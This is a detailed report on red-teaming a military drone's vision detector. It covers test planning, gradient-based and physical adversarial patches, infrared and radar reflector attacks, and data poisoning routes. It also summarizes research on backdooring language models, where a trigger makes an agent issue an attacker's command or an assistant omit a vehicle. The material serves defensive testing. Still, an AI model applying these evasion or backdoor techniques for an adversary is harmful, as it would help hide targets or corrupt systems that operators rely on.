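The team should document the attacks it rejects as thoroughly as those it selects, because most rejections depend on facts that could change. If the contractor upgrades the assistant to read images directly, text on a truck roof could become an input to a language model, and the team would have to reconsider prompt injection. The team should record the fact behind each rejection and who will notice if it changes. The Department of War already requires programs to reassess cyber risk after software releases, new interfaces and new attack techniques. The drone's monthly model update would be a natural time to check the rejections.

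Program managers may also be tempted to drop a technique, such as a certain pattern, because everyone already knows it defeats the detector and paying to demonstrate that seems pointless. The Department of War forbids this in cyber testing, where plans may not exclude a component because it has an unfixed weakness or because the testers know it will fail. The rule makes sense for model attacks too, since a commander who knows that a pattern works in the laboratory still does not know how many convoys it would hide.

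The cyber manual also requires the group to decide what to test first by using a mission-based cyber risk assessment, in which people playing attackers and defenders talk through possible attacks with operators and engineers. Test plans must draw on the latest results, but according to the manual these should "inform, and not limit," later testing. The table above should also inform testing without limiting it.

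### Joining techniques into attack chains

A test plan needs more than a list of techniques, because real attackers combine them. In the crashed drone example, the intelligence unit's engineers copy the model from the onboard computer, use the copy to design a roof pattern, print it and fit it to a missile carrier. The carrier's crew then drives under another drone. The attack fails if the memory is encrypted, if the pattern works only on a screen, or if the analyst notices something odd in the footage.

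Testing the whole chain at once would be slow and would waste flights whenever an early step failed. The Department of War allows teams to split a chain into separate events, provided they collect the data they would have needed from a single test. One group of testers could try to read the memory of a grounded drone while another uses a white card and a copy of the model to design patterns. Even if the memory is well protected, the program still learns what would happen if an enemy got past the protection some other way.

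Splitting the chain between test groups can also give misleading results. Developers often compress a model to run on a small computer. A pattern designed against the contractor's original may not work on the compressed version that flies, and one designed against the compressed version may work better than anyone expected. The Department of Defense tells testers to consider the effects of compression and conversion. The pattern group should therefore get the same file that the memory group is trying to extract.

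A white card also changes what a result means. If an update attack succeeds after testers were given access to the server, the result shows how much damage an intruder could do, but not how hard it is to break in. If the report omits the white card, a reader may conclude that the server is easy to break into. The Department of War therefore says that cyber test reports should disclose the use of white cards.

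### Defining success in mission terms

Before testing begins, the team has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Researchers usually measure evasion by the share of images in which the model fails, but this can be a poor measure of how much an attack affects the mission.

Suppose a pattern hides a truck in 90 percent of video frames, and the drone records 200 frames as it passes. The detector still finds the truck in about 20 of them. If the software reports a vehicle after a single detection, the truck appears in the summary and the attack fails. If the software waits for ten detections in a row to avoid false alarms, the truck will probably never appear. The attack's success therefore depends on the reporting rule, which a test of the detector alone would not cover.

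A better criterion for the drone is whether the analyst learns of the missile carrier in time to act. It covers every part of the system between the camera and the analyst, and it works for decoys as well as patterns. Testing it requires real analysts, or people with similar training, who do not know which flights contain an attack. Under Manual 5000.101, users' ability to recognize and react to unexpected behavior already informs operational evaluations.

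The team also needs a baseline, because the detector will miss some ordinary trucks, especially in haze or at steep angles. Without one, the testers might think the pattern caused misses that would have happened anyway. Each attack flight should therefore have a matching flight with the same vehicle, route and light but no pattern.

### Getting the data and the model

Many of these tests depend on material that belongs to the contractor. Under Manual 5000.101, the program manager must ensure that test organizations have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers are also supposed to work with the program manager on contract terms covering the architecture, the trained parameters and the training settings. For cyber tests, the Department of War also calls for access to the contractor's laboratories and, where applicable, the right to reverse-engineer software.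 If a program asks for any of this after signing the contract, the contractor may refuse or charge heavily for it.

Full access lets the red team measure the worst case, but it can spoil tests of weaker attackers, because a tester who has studied the detector's parameters cannot forget them when playing the truck crew's engineers. The simplest solution is to have a second group play the engineers and to give that group only what the enemy would have, such as public images of similar vehicles.

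The contractor also should not see everything the red team has. The Department of Defense requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the training data and that testers keep from the developers. Attack materials need the same protection. If the contractor trained the detector on photographs of the red team's roof patterns, the detector might learn to recognize those few patterns and still fail against a new one. The drone would then do much better on the next test without being much safer. The contractor needs some examples to fix the problem, so the red team could hand over half the patterns and keep the rest for the retest.

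### Running the tests and recording them

The cheapest tests come first. The team can try patterns on stored images, then run the detector on the actual onboard computer, before booking a range, trucks and aircraft. The Department of War exempts closed test ranges from the usual security authorizations and from the requirement to use a certified red team, which makes early work on cyberattacks easier. The program manager has to budget for spare drones for attacks that may destroy equipment.

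Poisoning tests need a different kind of repetition because training involves chance, and the same footage can produce a somewhat different model each time. Manual 5000.101 tells testers to account for this. If the team adds staged footage of striped tarpaulins to a copy of the training set and retrains once, a failure may be due to chance. Retraining several times with the staged footage and several times without it would better show whether the footage caused the failure.

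Before a cyber test starts, a readiness review checks the rules of engagement, including the lists of what the team may and may not attack. The plan also has to state how far the team can explore and adapt. This freedom is valuable in tests based on a catalog. If the testers notice that the detector misses trucks next to water, they should be able to spend an afternoon testing it on riverbanks, even though no catalog entry mentions them. The Department of War requires them to record such departures from the plan, along with the new conditions and the reasons for the change.

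The record should let another team repeat the test. The example below is invented, but most of its rows correspond to information the department wants in cyber test reports.

| Item | Entry for one roof-pattern test |
|---|---|
| Catalog entries | Physical Countermeasures, Craft Adversarial Data, Evade AI Model (ATLAS, July 2026) |
| Attacker | Intelligence unit with a captured drone |
| White card | The team received the model file |
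| System tested | September model, compressed, on the flight computer |
| Conditions | One truck, clear sky, midday, two altitudes |
| Success criterion | The analyst does not report the truck |
| Result | Missed in 3 of 20 passes with the pattern and 1 of 20 without |
| Departures from the plan | No dusk flights because of wind |

The team needs more flights before it can tell whether the pattern affects the miss rate. The rate was three times as high on patterned passes, but if the pattern had no effect, chance would still put at least three of the four misses there about 30 percent of the time. The missing dusk flights also matter, since a convoy commander could wait until evening.

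### Software that links catalogs to tests

MITRE offers several tools that save planners some of this work. Arsenal, the CALDERA plugin, is the closest to actual testing. CALDERA runs scripted actions on a test network in the order a planner chooses, so a team could use it to rehearse an intrusion into the drone's ground station after each software update. This fits the instruction in Manual 5000.101 to automate testing as far as possible. CALDERA is of little use for testing roof patterns, because someone has to print them and drive them around.

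ATLAS Navigator, a tool for planning and record-keeping, displays the catalog as a grid. A planner can color techniques, add notes and save the result as a file called a layer. The drone team could keep one layer for the techniques it selected and another for those it has tried, then compare them to see which ones it still has to try. The notes matter more than the colors, because a colored cell looks the same after one flight at noon as after fifty in all kinds of weather. Counting the cells gives a coverage score, which has other problems.

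MITRE's SAFE-AI matches threats to AI systems with security controls, the safeguards that an organization is supposed to have in place. A red team can work backward from a control to an attack that tests it. For example, if the program relies on digital signatures to stop anyone from altering the model file, the team should try to install an unsigned one. The mapping is least helpful against attacks from outside the system, such as a farmer hanging up a tarpaulin, because passwords and signatures can't prevent them.

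The Department of War has its own guidance on controls for AI, the AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, under rules that took effect in September 2026, parts of the department that develop proprietary software may use only AI services built to the guide's requirements. Such controls do not replace attack tests. The department states in its cyber manual that the risk management process, through which officials authorize systems to operate, will not supersede the manual's test procedures.

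### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't easily tell how closely defense programs follow any of this. Test teams mark and handle their reports under security classification rules because a list of successful attacks would be useful to an enemy. The public lost another source on July 30, 2026, when the Pentagon's weapons testing office moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a restricted network. According to The Straits Times, the department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of its vulnerabilities.

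It is also unclear whether any NATO member state plans its tests from ATLAS. The exploratory team that MITRE started with the alliance in 2023 shows only an interest in threats to AI-enabled systems. A shared catalog could be particularly useful to an alliance, because members could compare which techniques they had tried without revealing which ones had worked.

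## Evasion of fielded models

Engineers design the roof patterns in the test plan on a computer, adjusting the colors until the detector's confidence falls. They then print the patterns and test how much of the effect remains in print, at a distance and in daylight. In published trials with cars filmed from above, some printed patterns worked about as well as they had on screen, and others lost most of their effect.

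### Changing the pixels

Developers train a model by lowering its loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. To evade the finished model, an attacker leaves the model alone and changes the input so that the loss rises. The basic problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and $\delta$ is the change, a list of the same length. The model is $f$, and its parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. The correct answer is $y$ (for example, "truck, here"), and $L$ is the loss. The size of the change is $\|\delta\|_p$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size the attacker accepts. The letter $p$ sets how the attacker measures size. With $p=\infty$, size is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker can alter the whole image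 slightly. With $p=0$, size is the number of altered pixels, so the attacker can completely repaint a small area, which is closer to a sticker.

An attacker who has the parameters can compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss. Vassilev and colleagues describe two common ways of using it. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and trims the total change back to the allowed size after each one.

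Changes too small to see can be enough to evade a detector. Suppose a detector's score were a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with each weight about 0.02 or −0.02. An attacker who shifted every pixel by 0.01, each in the direction that lowers the score, would lower it by about 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 points, and nobody looking at the picture would notice. Real detectors are more complicated, but many respond to small changes roughly as this sum does.

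The limit $\epsilon$ matters when a person might look at the image. A truck crew may not care how noticeable its roof is, but it is limited by the size of the roof, the colors a printer can produce and the time it takes to attach the pattern.

### Patterns that have to work outdoors

The crew also cannot choose the photograph. The drone may be high or low, directly overhead or off to one side, and the sun may be out or not. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern that raises the loss on average over many possible photographs:

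$$\max_{a\in A}\;\mathbb{E}_{(d,\varphi,\ell,n)\sim T}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(R(s,a;d,\varphi,\ell)+n),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $a$ now stands for a physical object, such as a pattern of a certain size in a certain place, and $A$ is the set of objects the enemy can make and install. The function $R$ gives the image the camera would record of scene $s$ from distance $d$ and angle $\varphi$ in lighting $\ell$, and $n$ is sensor noise. $T$ describes how often each combination of conditions occurs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The model, its parameters, the loss and the correct answer are the same as before. In practice, a computer draws many random combinations, creates an artificial photograph for each and averages the loss. Vassilev and colleagues call this approach expectation over transformation.

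Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used a version of this to hide cars. They lowered the highest objectness score in each image, which is the detector's confidence that a region contains any object. They also penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. For each artificial photograph, they rotated the pattern by up to 20 degrees and varied its size, brightness, contrast and noise.

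The weight of the smoothness penalty has to be chosen carefully. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied it for strips laid around a car and tested the results on screen. The strips lowered objectness by 33 percent without the penalty and by 81 percent with a weight of 1. A weight of 40 made the strips nearly uniform in color, and they lowered objectness by 47 percent. A red team that tries one setting and fails has therefore learned little about what an enemy who tries more settings could do.

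$T$ is the enemy's guess about how the drone will fly. If the drone passes at the same height every morning, the enemy can easily guess this and fit the pattern to a narrow range of views. If the flights vary, the enemy has to make the same pattern work in more conditions, which probably weakens it in each. The average can also mislead the enemy, because a pattern that works in 80 percent of conditions fails if every approach to the road falls in the other 20 percent.

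### What an enemy can control

An enemy on the ground can paint its vehicles, cover them with mud or netting, change their outline with a false load, or set out decoys. It also controls much of what its vehicles emit, including engine heat and lights, and it can shine a laser at a camera lens or put out metal reflectors against radar. It can wait for dusk or fog before moving, or join a column of civilian trucks.

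An adversary seldom controls the pixels after the camera has recorded them. That would require breaking into the drone's computer or its data link, and an intruder with that much access has better options than adjusting pixels. The first formula still gives testers an easy way to look for weaknesses, but success with it does not show that anyone could produce the same image from the ground.

Human observers also constrain attackers, because many adversarial patterns are easy for a person to spot, as *VFACamou* (2026) points out. It proposes clothing that hides soldiers from drones and is meant to fool both people and detectors. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) instead restricts the pattern to a fixed palette of camouflage colors. Our drone's analyst reads summaries and may never see the footage, so a gaudy roof would pose little risk to the enemy at first. But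 once someone reviewed the footage, the pattern would make every vehicle that carried it easy to identify.

### Who could mount which attack

A white-box attack requires the detector's parameters. The technical intelligence unit has them from the crashed drone, and an intruder in the contractor's network could copy them. Du and colleagues mention an easier case, in which the attacker knows that the target comes from an open-source implementation. If our contractor had started from a public detector and adjusted it with its own footage, the enemy could download that public detector and work from a model fairly similar to ours.

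The truck crew's engineers would have to design their pattern on a substitute detector and rely on the attack transferring to the real one. This can work because models trained for the same task often learn similar boundaries between classes. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that found that transfer depends mainly on the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

Transfer is unreliable for any particular pair of models. Du and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that attacks designed on one generation of the popular YOLO detectors did not transfer well to the next. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, found a more favorable case in simulated radar attacks, where arrangements designed on one model fooled it 69.1 percent of the time and a different model 76.9 percent. Most of their other substitutes did worse on unfamiliar targets, and one target resisted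 all of them better than the other targets did. A red team playing the engineers should therefore try several substitutes, since a single failed transfer may only reflect an unlucky choice.

In a query attack, the attacker submits an image, reads the model's output, changes the image slightly and tries again. Some methods use the model's confidence scores to estimate the gradient. Others need only the final label and search along the boundary between correct and incorrect labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An early method for camouflaging vehicles also relied on repeated queries. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), Zhang and colleagues trained a second network to predict how a detector would score a camouflaged vehicle in a simulator, then searched for the pattern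 with the lowest predicted score.

None of this is available to a crew on the road. Each query would require a drone to fly past, and the crew would not see the detector's output. Even if they could, collecting 1,000 outputs at ten passes a day would take more than three months, and the contractor would have replaced the detector about three times by then.

Repeated engagements give the enemy much poorer feedback. If artillery fire arrives soon after a drone passes over a truck, something probably saw it. If none arrives, the detector may have missed the truck, or the analyst may have had a more important target. If shelling follows 30 percent of passes over plain trucks and 15 percent of passes over patterned ones, the enemy would need about 120 passes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. An army could collect that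 many over a few months, which would be enough to choose among three or four patterns that its engineers had designed on substitute models, but not to tune thousands of colors.

Testers can imitate the enemy's limited feedback by telling the red team only whether a simulated strike followed each pass by the drone. The drone's owners can also make evasion harder by not publishing footage with the detector's boxes drawn on it, since every such frame shows the enemy what the detector found and what it missed.

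### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 meters

Du and colleagues ran one of the first physical trials of patches against an aerial detector. The trial is old for the field, but its data are unusually detailed. The team retrained a YOLOv3 detector on overhead pictures of cars and attacked it with full knowledge of its parameters. One patch was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters for the roof. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 meters long, laid on the ground around the car. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 meters up, and a car park from a drone at 60 meters.

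The table shows how much the patches reduced objectness. The random patterns were the same size as the optimized ones, but Du and colleagues tested them only on screen.

| Site and patch | Random pattern, on screen | Optimized, on screen | Optimized, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% on two cars |
| Side street, strips on the ground | 22% | 81% | 57% on a gray car, 25% on a white one |
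| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 79% on a blue car, 49% on a gray one, 25% on a white one |

The columns are not exactly comparable, because the screen figures average the reduction for each car, while the printed figures compare average scores from separate footage with and without the patch. Still, the strips appeared most effective on screen and were clearly less effective outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disturb the relation between the strips and the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, also put patterns around their targets and claim good transfer between aerial detectors.

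Results for the white car show the risk of relying on one site. With a roof patch in sunlight, the car's score fell by 71 percent on the side street but by only 25 percent in the car park. The sites differed in height, camera, background and the pattern itself, so the results don't show which of these mattered. A 25 percent drop may also be too small to hide a car. From 0.9, roughly the score the detector gave unpatched cars in the published examples, it would leave about 0.67, still above the 0.5 threshold that Du and colleagues used for counting a detection.

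The sample is also small. Du and colleagues recorded 5,783 frames with patches, which at 25 frames a second is less than four minutes of video of three cars. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the trial amounts to eleven combinations of car, patch, lighting and motion. Woo and Lee's 2026 publication adds screen tests but reprints the same physical measurements, with no second outdoor trial.

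Woo and Lee's screen tests show that the result depends on the measure. They conclude that simulating weather while designing a patch does not help, because patches designed that way reduced objectness less. But they also report mean average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects and false alarms, and by that measure the patches designed with simulated weather did more damage in all six comparisons. On ordinary images, for example, roof patches designed without weather cut the score from 56 to 6.0, and those designed with weather cut it to 4.1. Objectness is therefore more useful for diagnosis than for judging whether an attack succeeded.

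### Infrared and radar

A thermal camera records heat, so a printed pattern may be invisible to it. The attacker needs surfaces at different temperatures, or materials with different emissivity, which is how readily a surface gives off heat as infrared light. *MEC-Patch* (2026) describes a single patch meant to fool visible and infrared cameras together. The design draws on about 20 industrial materials, including metals, polymers and coatings, with properties taken from standard databases. The test data include 28,439 pairs of visible and infrared drone images. A real panel would collect dust and dew, which could shift its emissivity from the database value within a day.

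*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes cold patches that people wear. In its digital tests, each patch had to work across all the images in a dataset, and success rates varied widely by detector and dataset. On one dataset, the attack succeeded 78 percent of the time against one detector and 20 percent against another. Against YOLOv3, the success rate ranged from 36 to 86 percent depending on the dataset. The physical tests involved people, so they are little evidence of how the patches would work on a truck with a hot engine and a sun-heated roof.

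Synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud, sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into an image. Lemeire and colleagues studied how to use corner reflectors to disrupt a model that recognizes vehicles in such images. A corner reflector consists of three metal plates joined at right angles, which send radar back toward its source. Each reflector in the study was 30 centimeters across and covered about a quarter of the compass, so four could cover every direction.

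Earlier simulations had assumed that the attacker knew where the radar would be. Lemeire and colleagues removed that assumption by averaging the loss over many viewing angles, as in the second formula. They described the physical object $a$ with thirteen numbers: two coordinates and a tilt for each reflector, and one compass direction for the whole set. They tested the attack on images of ten vehicle types from a US military collection of the 1990s.

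Four reflectors in optimized positions caused a wrong label in 69.1 percent of the images that the model had previously recognized. Four in random positions that still covered every direction did so in 7.4 percent. With three optimized reflectors the rate was 40.7 percent, and with eight it was 82.2 percent. The attacker knew the model and the radar's specifications. Any wrong label counted as a success, even one that would be of little use to a tank's crew, such as the label for another kind of tank.

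The whole study is a simulation, and Lemeire and colleagues know of no physical demonstration of any such attack on synthetic aperture radar. There is therefore no measurement of how much less effective the attack would be in reality. A range test could start by checking how much the crew's placement accuracy matters, moving each reflector half a meter from its planned position and measuring how much of the 69 percent remains.

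### GARD and defended detectors

In 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a program to develop defenses that would hold against broad classes of attack. Researchers had kept proposing defenses against one type of attack, and others had kept defeating them with a slightly different one. GARD also paid for tools to test defenses, including Armory, a platform for running attacks and defenses under repeatable conditions, and extensions to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library from IBM. MITRE contributed APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. The program has ended, and DARPA's later SABER program funds red-teaming of battlefield AI.

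The tools are public, so red teams and enemies can both use them. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, keeps a copy of ATLAS that lists the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox among the research libraries an attacker could use. A red team can reasonably assume that an enemy's engineers have the toolbox too.

The difficulty that prompted GARD remains. Vassilev and colleagues cite one group that bypassed 13 published defenses with adaptive attacks and another that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Adversarial training, in which developers add attack images with correct labels to the training data, has held up better. It usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images, so the drone might resist roof patterns but miss more plain trucks.

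Suppose the contractor adds a second model that raises an alarm when it finds an odd pattern on a vehicle, as Woo and Lee suggest. Last year's patch will probably set it off, and the contractor may report that the problem is solved. An adaptive red team would design a new patch to maximize $L-\lambda D$, where $D$ is the second model's alarm score and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker prioritizes avoiding it. The team would try several values of $\lambda$, because too low a value triggers the alarm and too high a value may produce a harmless pattern.

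### Ordinary camouflage and decoys

An army that owns nets, paint and inflatable trucks may not need mathematically optimized attacks. The best evidence in these studies comes from the random patterns in Woo and Lee's screen tests. The detector's mean average precision was 56 with no patches, 20 with random patterns on the roofs, and 6 with optimized ones. By this measure, covering part of the roof with something unfamiliar achieved nearly three-quarters of the optimized patterns' effect. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimized patterns, which fits their results for strips on either side of the car but not those for roofs.

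Exploiting the weather takes even less effort. Simulated snow, rain, fog and changes of light lowered the same score from 56 to 34 without a patch, so a convoy commander who waits for fog is also evading the detector.

Criminals have also used simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of running an optimization. The face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks.

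Netting looks like the better choice for hiding a parked truck from an ordinary camera. It also works against people and requires no knowledge of the detector. Optimized patterns may be worth the effort on a moving truck, which cannot stay under a net, or when the enemy wants a particular wrong answer, such as a missile carrier labeled as a bus. Optimization matters more against radar, where randomly placed reflectors hardly worked. These studies did not compare netting with optimized patterns in the field, so a defense program would have to measure the difference itself.

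Decoys may suit the enemy just as well, provided that ten inflatable trucks cost less than the analyst time or ammunition spent on them.

The catalogs give little coverage to simple concealment methods such as netting, smoke, mud and waiting for bad weather. The ATLAS entry on physical countermeasures includes disguises and decoys but none of these methods. In the NIST taxonomy, evasion usually means a small, calculated change to an input, so netting fits only under a broad reading of the term. A red team that tests only the cataloged examples could spend its budget on printed patterns and never test whether the model can detect a truck parked under a tree.

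### What a test has to vary

Viewing angle is the easiest condition to vary in simulation. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), the researchers put a camouflaged car into a driving simulator and photographed it from eight elevations at 2-degree steps around the car, which gives 1,440 views for each setting. The highest elevation was 60 degrees, so they didn't test the view from directly overhead, which a reconnaissance drone often has. They designed the camouflage on YOLOv3 and also tested it on several other kinds of detector, which is good practice for anyone whose detector changes every month.

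Simulation also leaves out some real-world conditions. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) claims success against unfamiliar detectors and in the physical world, but its method does not explicitly model three-dimensional shape, materials or viewpoint. Woo and Lee say their weather tests leave out moving shadows and partial cover from trees and buildings. The researchers do not claim physical stealth for the palette-limited camouflage and first want controlled studies of printing, color, fabric folds and human reactions.

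For the drone, a field test should cover at least the conditions in this table.

| Condition | Values to include |
|---|---|
| Height and angle | The usual flight profile, plus one higher and one more oblique |
| Light and weather | Sun, shade, haze and dusk |
| Vehicle | Several colors and types, parked and moving |
| Sensor | Every camera the drone may carry, with its normal video compression |
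| Detector | The current version and the next monthly update |
| Covering | None, a random pattern, ordinary netting, the optimized pattern |
| Wear | Fresh from the printer, and after a day on a dirt road |

Flying every combination would take far too many flights, since three flight profiles, four kinds of light, three vehicles and four coverings make 144 conditions before any repeats. The team can run the full set in simulation, then fly the conditions in which the simulated attack comes close to failing and those most likely in the mission. It should also fly a few conditions in which the simulation's result is clear-cut, because an error there would cast doubt on the other results.

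Each pass should count as one trial, however many frames it produces, and the crew should remove and refit the pattern between passes so that placement errors vary as they would in the field. If the model detects a patterned truck in all 20 independent passes, the true escape rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. That might be tolerable for a convoy of ten trucks, but the program would probably want more flights for a single missile carrier.

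## Poisoning of training data and the model supply chain

An enemy can influence a detector by poisoning its training data, rather than painting truck roofs to fool whatever detector the contractor has trained. The enemy has to act weeks or years before the battle, though, and may not find out whether the attack worked until its trucks are on the road.

### An attack with two levels

The attacker chooses some training examples, the developer trains a model on them along with everything else, and the attacker's success depends on how that model behaves:

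$$\max_{P\in Q}\; S\big(\theta^*(P)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in C\,\cup P}L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

Here $C$ is the set of clean examples and $P$ is the poison. $Q$ contains every set of examples the attacker could get into the training data, so it limits the number of poisoned examples and sometimes their labels. The right-hand side is ordinary training, in which the developer looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest total loss. $S$ measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal. For the orange-striped tarpaulins, $S$ might be the share of covered missile carriers that the detector labels as civilian, minus a penalty for any drop in ordinary accuracy that could make the contractor suspicious.

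Finding the most effective poison exactly would mean retraining the model for every possible choice. Attackers who know the model and data can use mathematical shortcuts, and others can design the poison on a substitute model. An army using tarpaulins to poison the data would probably pick a conspicuous pattern and repeat it as often as possible, rather than use either method.

Different scores give different kinds of poisoning.

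| Type | Attacker's aim | Example for the drone | What the owners might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Worse performance on everything | An annotator swaps "truck" and "tank" at random | Lower accuracy in routine tests |
| Targeted | Wrong answers on a few chosen inputs | An annotator labels one type of missile carrier "bus" | Errors on that type, if the test images include it |
| Backdoor | Wrong answers whenever a trigger appears | The detector learns that orange stripes mean civilian | Nothing until someone shows it the stripes |

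Clean-label poisoning is a restriction on $Q$ and can serve any of the three aims.

Backdoors are much harder to notice than availability attacks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares the two on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. Wrong labels visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoors worked at least 96.7 percent of the time and lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, even in a test with a fifth of the training data poisoned. According to *DETOUR* (2026), object detectors with backdoors also perform normally on clean images.

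### Three routes into the detector

| Route | Access the attacker needs | When the attacker must act | What could reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data and downloaded models | Control of a web page that supplies the data, or a way to publish a model | Before the contractor downloads anything, perhaps years before combat | A file that no longer matches its published fingerprint, or a scan of the finished model |
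| Collection and labeling contractors | One annotator, or a login to the labeling system | Before the next training run, so weeks or months ahead | A second annotator's labels |
| Staged battlefield footage | Some trucks and a road that the drones watch | About three months ahead, with two for staging and one for the update | An object that suddenly becomes common in one area |

### Public data and downloaded models

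Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could buy expired domains on these lists and replace their pictures. Everyone who downloaded the dataset afterward would get the replacements. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 percent of the pictures in each of ten datasets, depending on the dataset. The captions would have stayed the same, but the attacker could have chosen domains with captions that suited the attack.

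Carlini and his coauthors knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. They warned the maintainers, who added cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file, to six of the ten datasets. A user who checks the hashes will reject any picture that has been replaced, but also any that a website has harmlessly resized. The hashes partly fix the weakness, but older models may have been trained on data that nobody checked. If a contractor builds the drone's detector on one of these models, the detector inherits the effects of that data.

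The success of a poisoning attack on a language model now seems to depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one.

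Gibberish is a simple behavior to plant, and more complicated ones may take more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger switched the output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the effect of that later training. They poisoned only the first stage, then used clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which a user at that company might type anyway. The model with 4 billion parameters issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of the prompts with such a path, compared with 13.1 percent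 for the model with 0.6 billion. The poison made up 0.1 percent of the training text, or about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The 250 documents in the earlier study contained 420,000 tokens. But the largest model still showed some effect when the poison made up 0.0005 percent of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study.

A similar attack on the drone's assistant might use the name of a missile carrier as the trigger and make the assistant leave that vehicle out of its summary. The attacker would not need access to the ground station, only to web pages that the model's developer collected years earlier. The amount of poisoned data required is hard to estimate because omitting a vehicle is a different behavior from typing a fixed command. Poisoning an assistant's memory or the documents it looks up is a separate attack that requires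 no retraining.

### Contractors who collect and label data

Annotators can falsify labels, which someone who controls only web pages or trucks cannot do. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) from outside contractors, and that an adversary could infiltrate these contractors. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

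A dishonest annotator may need only a few wrong labels to do damage. Suppose a contractor labels 20,000 images a month, 40 of which show missile carriers, and the annotator labels ten of those 40 as buses. The ten images are only 0.05 percent of the total, too few to noticeably change the overall accuracy, but they are a quarter of the month's examples of missile carriers. A second annotator who rechecks a random 5 percent of all images has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Rechecking 20 percent raises the chance to about 89 percent. But a single wrong label looks like an honest mistake, so the contractor would have to record who made each error and look for patterns.

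Someone who can edit the labeled files can also add objects that don't exist. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) describes such an attack on a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures. The attacker adds a trigger and fake object boxes to a random share of the training samples, leaving the correct boxes in place. The trained detector performs normally until the trigger appears, then reports many nonexistent objects. This backdoor targets availability, and routine accuracy tests would probably miss it. A drone program that switched to event cameras would have to check its training data for extra boxes as well as wrong class labels.

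### Footage that the enemy stages

An enemy can poison the training data of the drone's detector by staging scenes for the camera, without a password or an accomplice. The closest case that Vassilev and colleagues describe comes from industrial plants, where models monitor sensor readings for signs of a cyberattack. Operators often retrain these models on recent readings because a plant's normal behavior drifts. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during the retraining period can train the model to accept the readings that a later attack will produce. Retraining the drone's detector every month gives an enemy the same opportunity.

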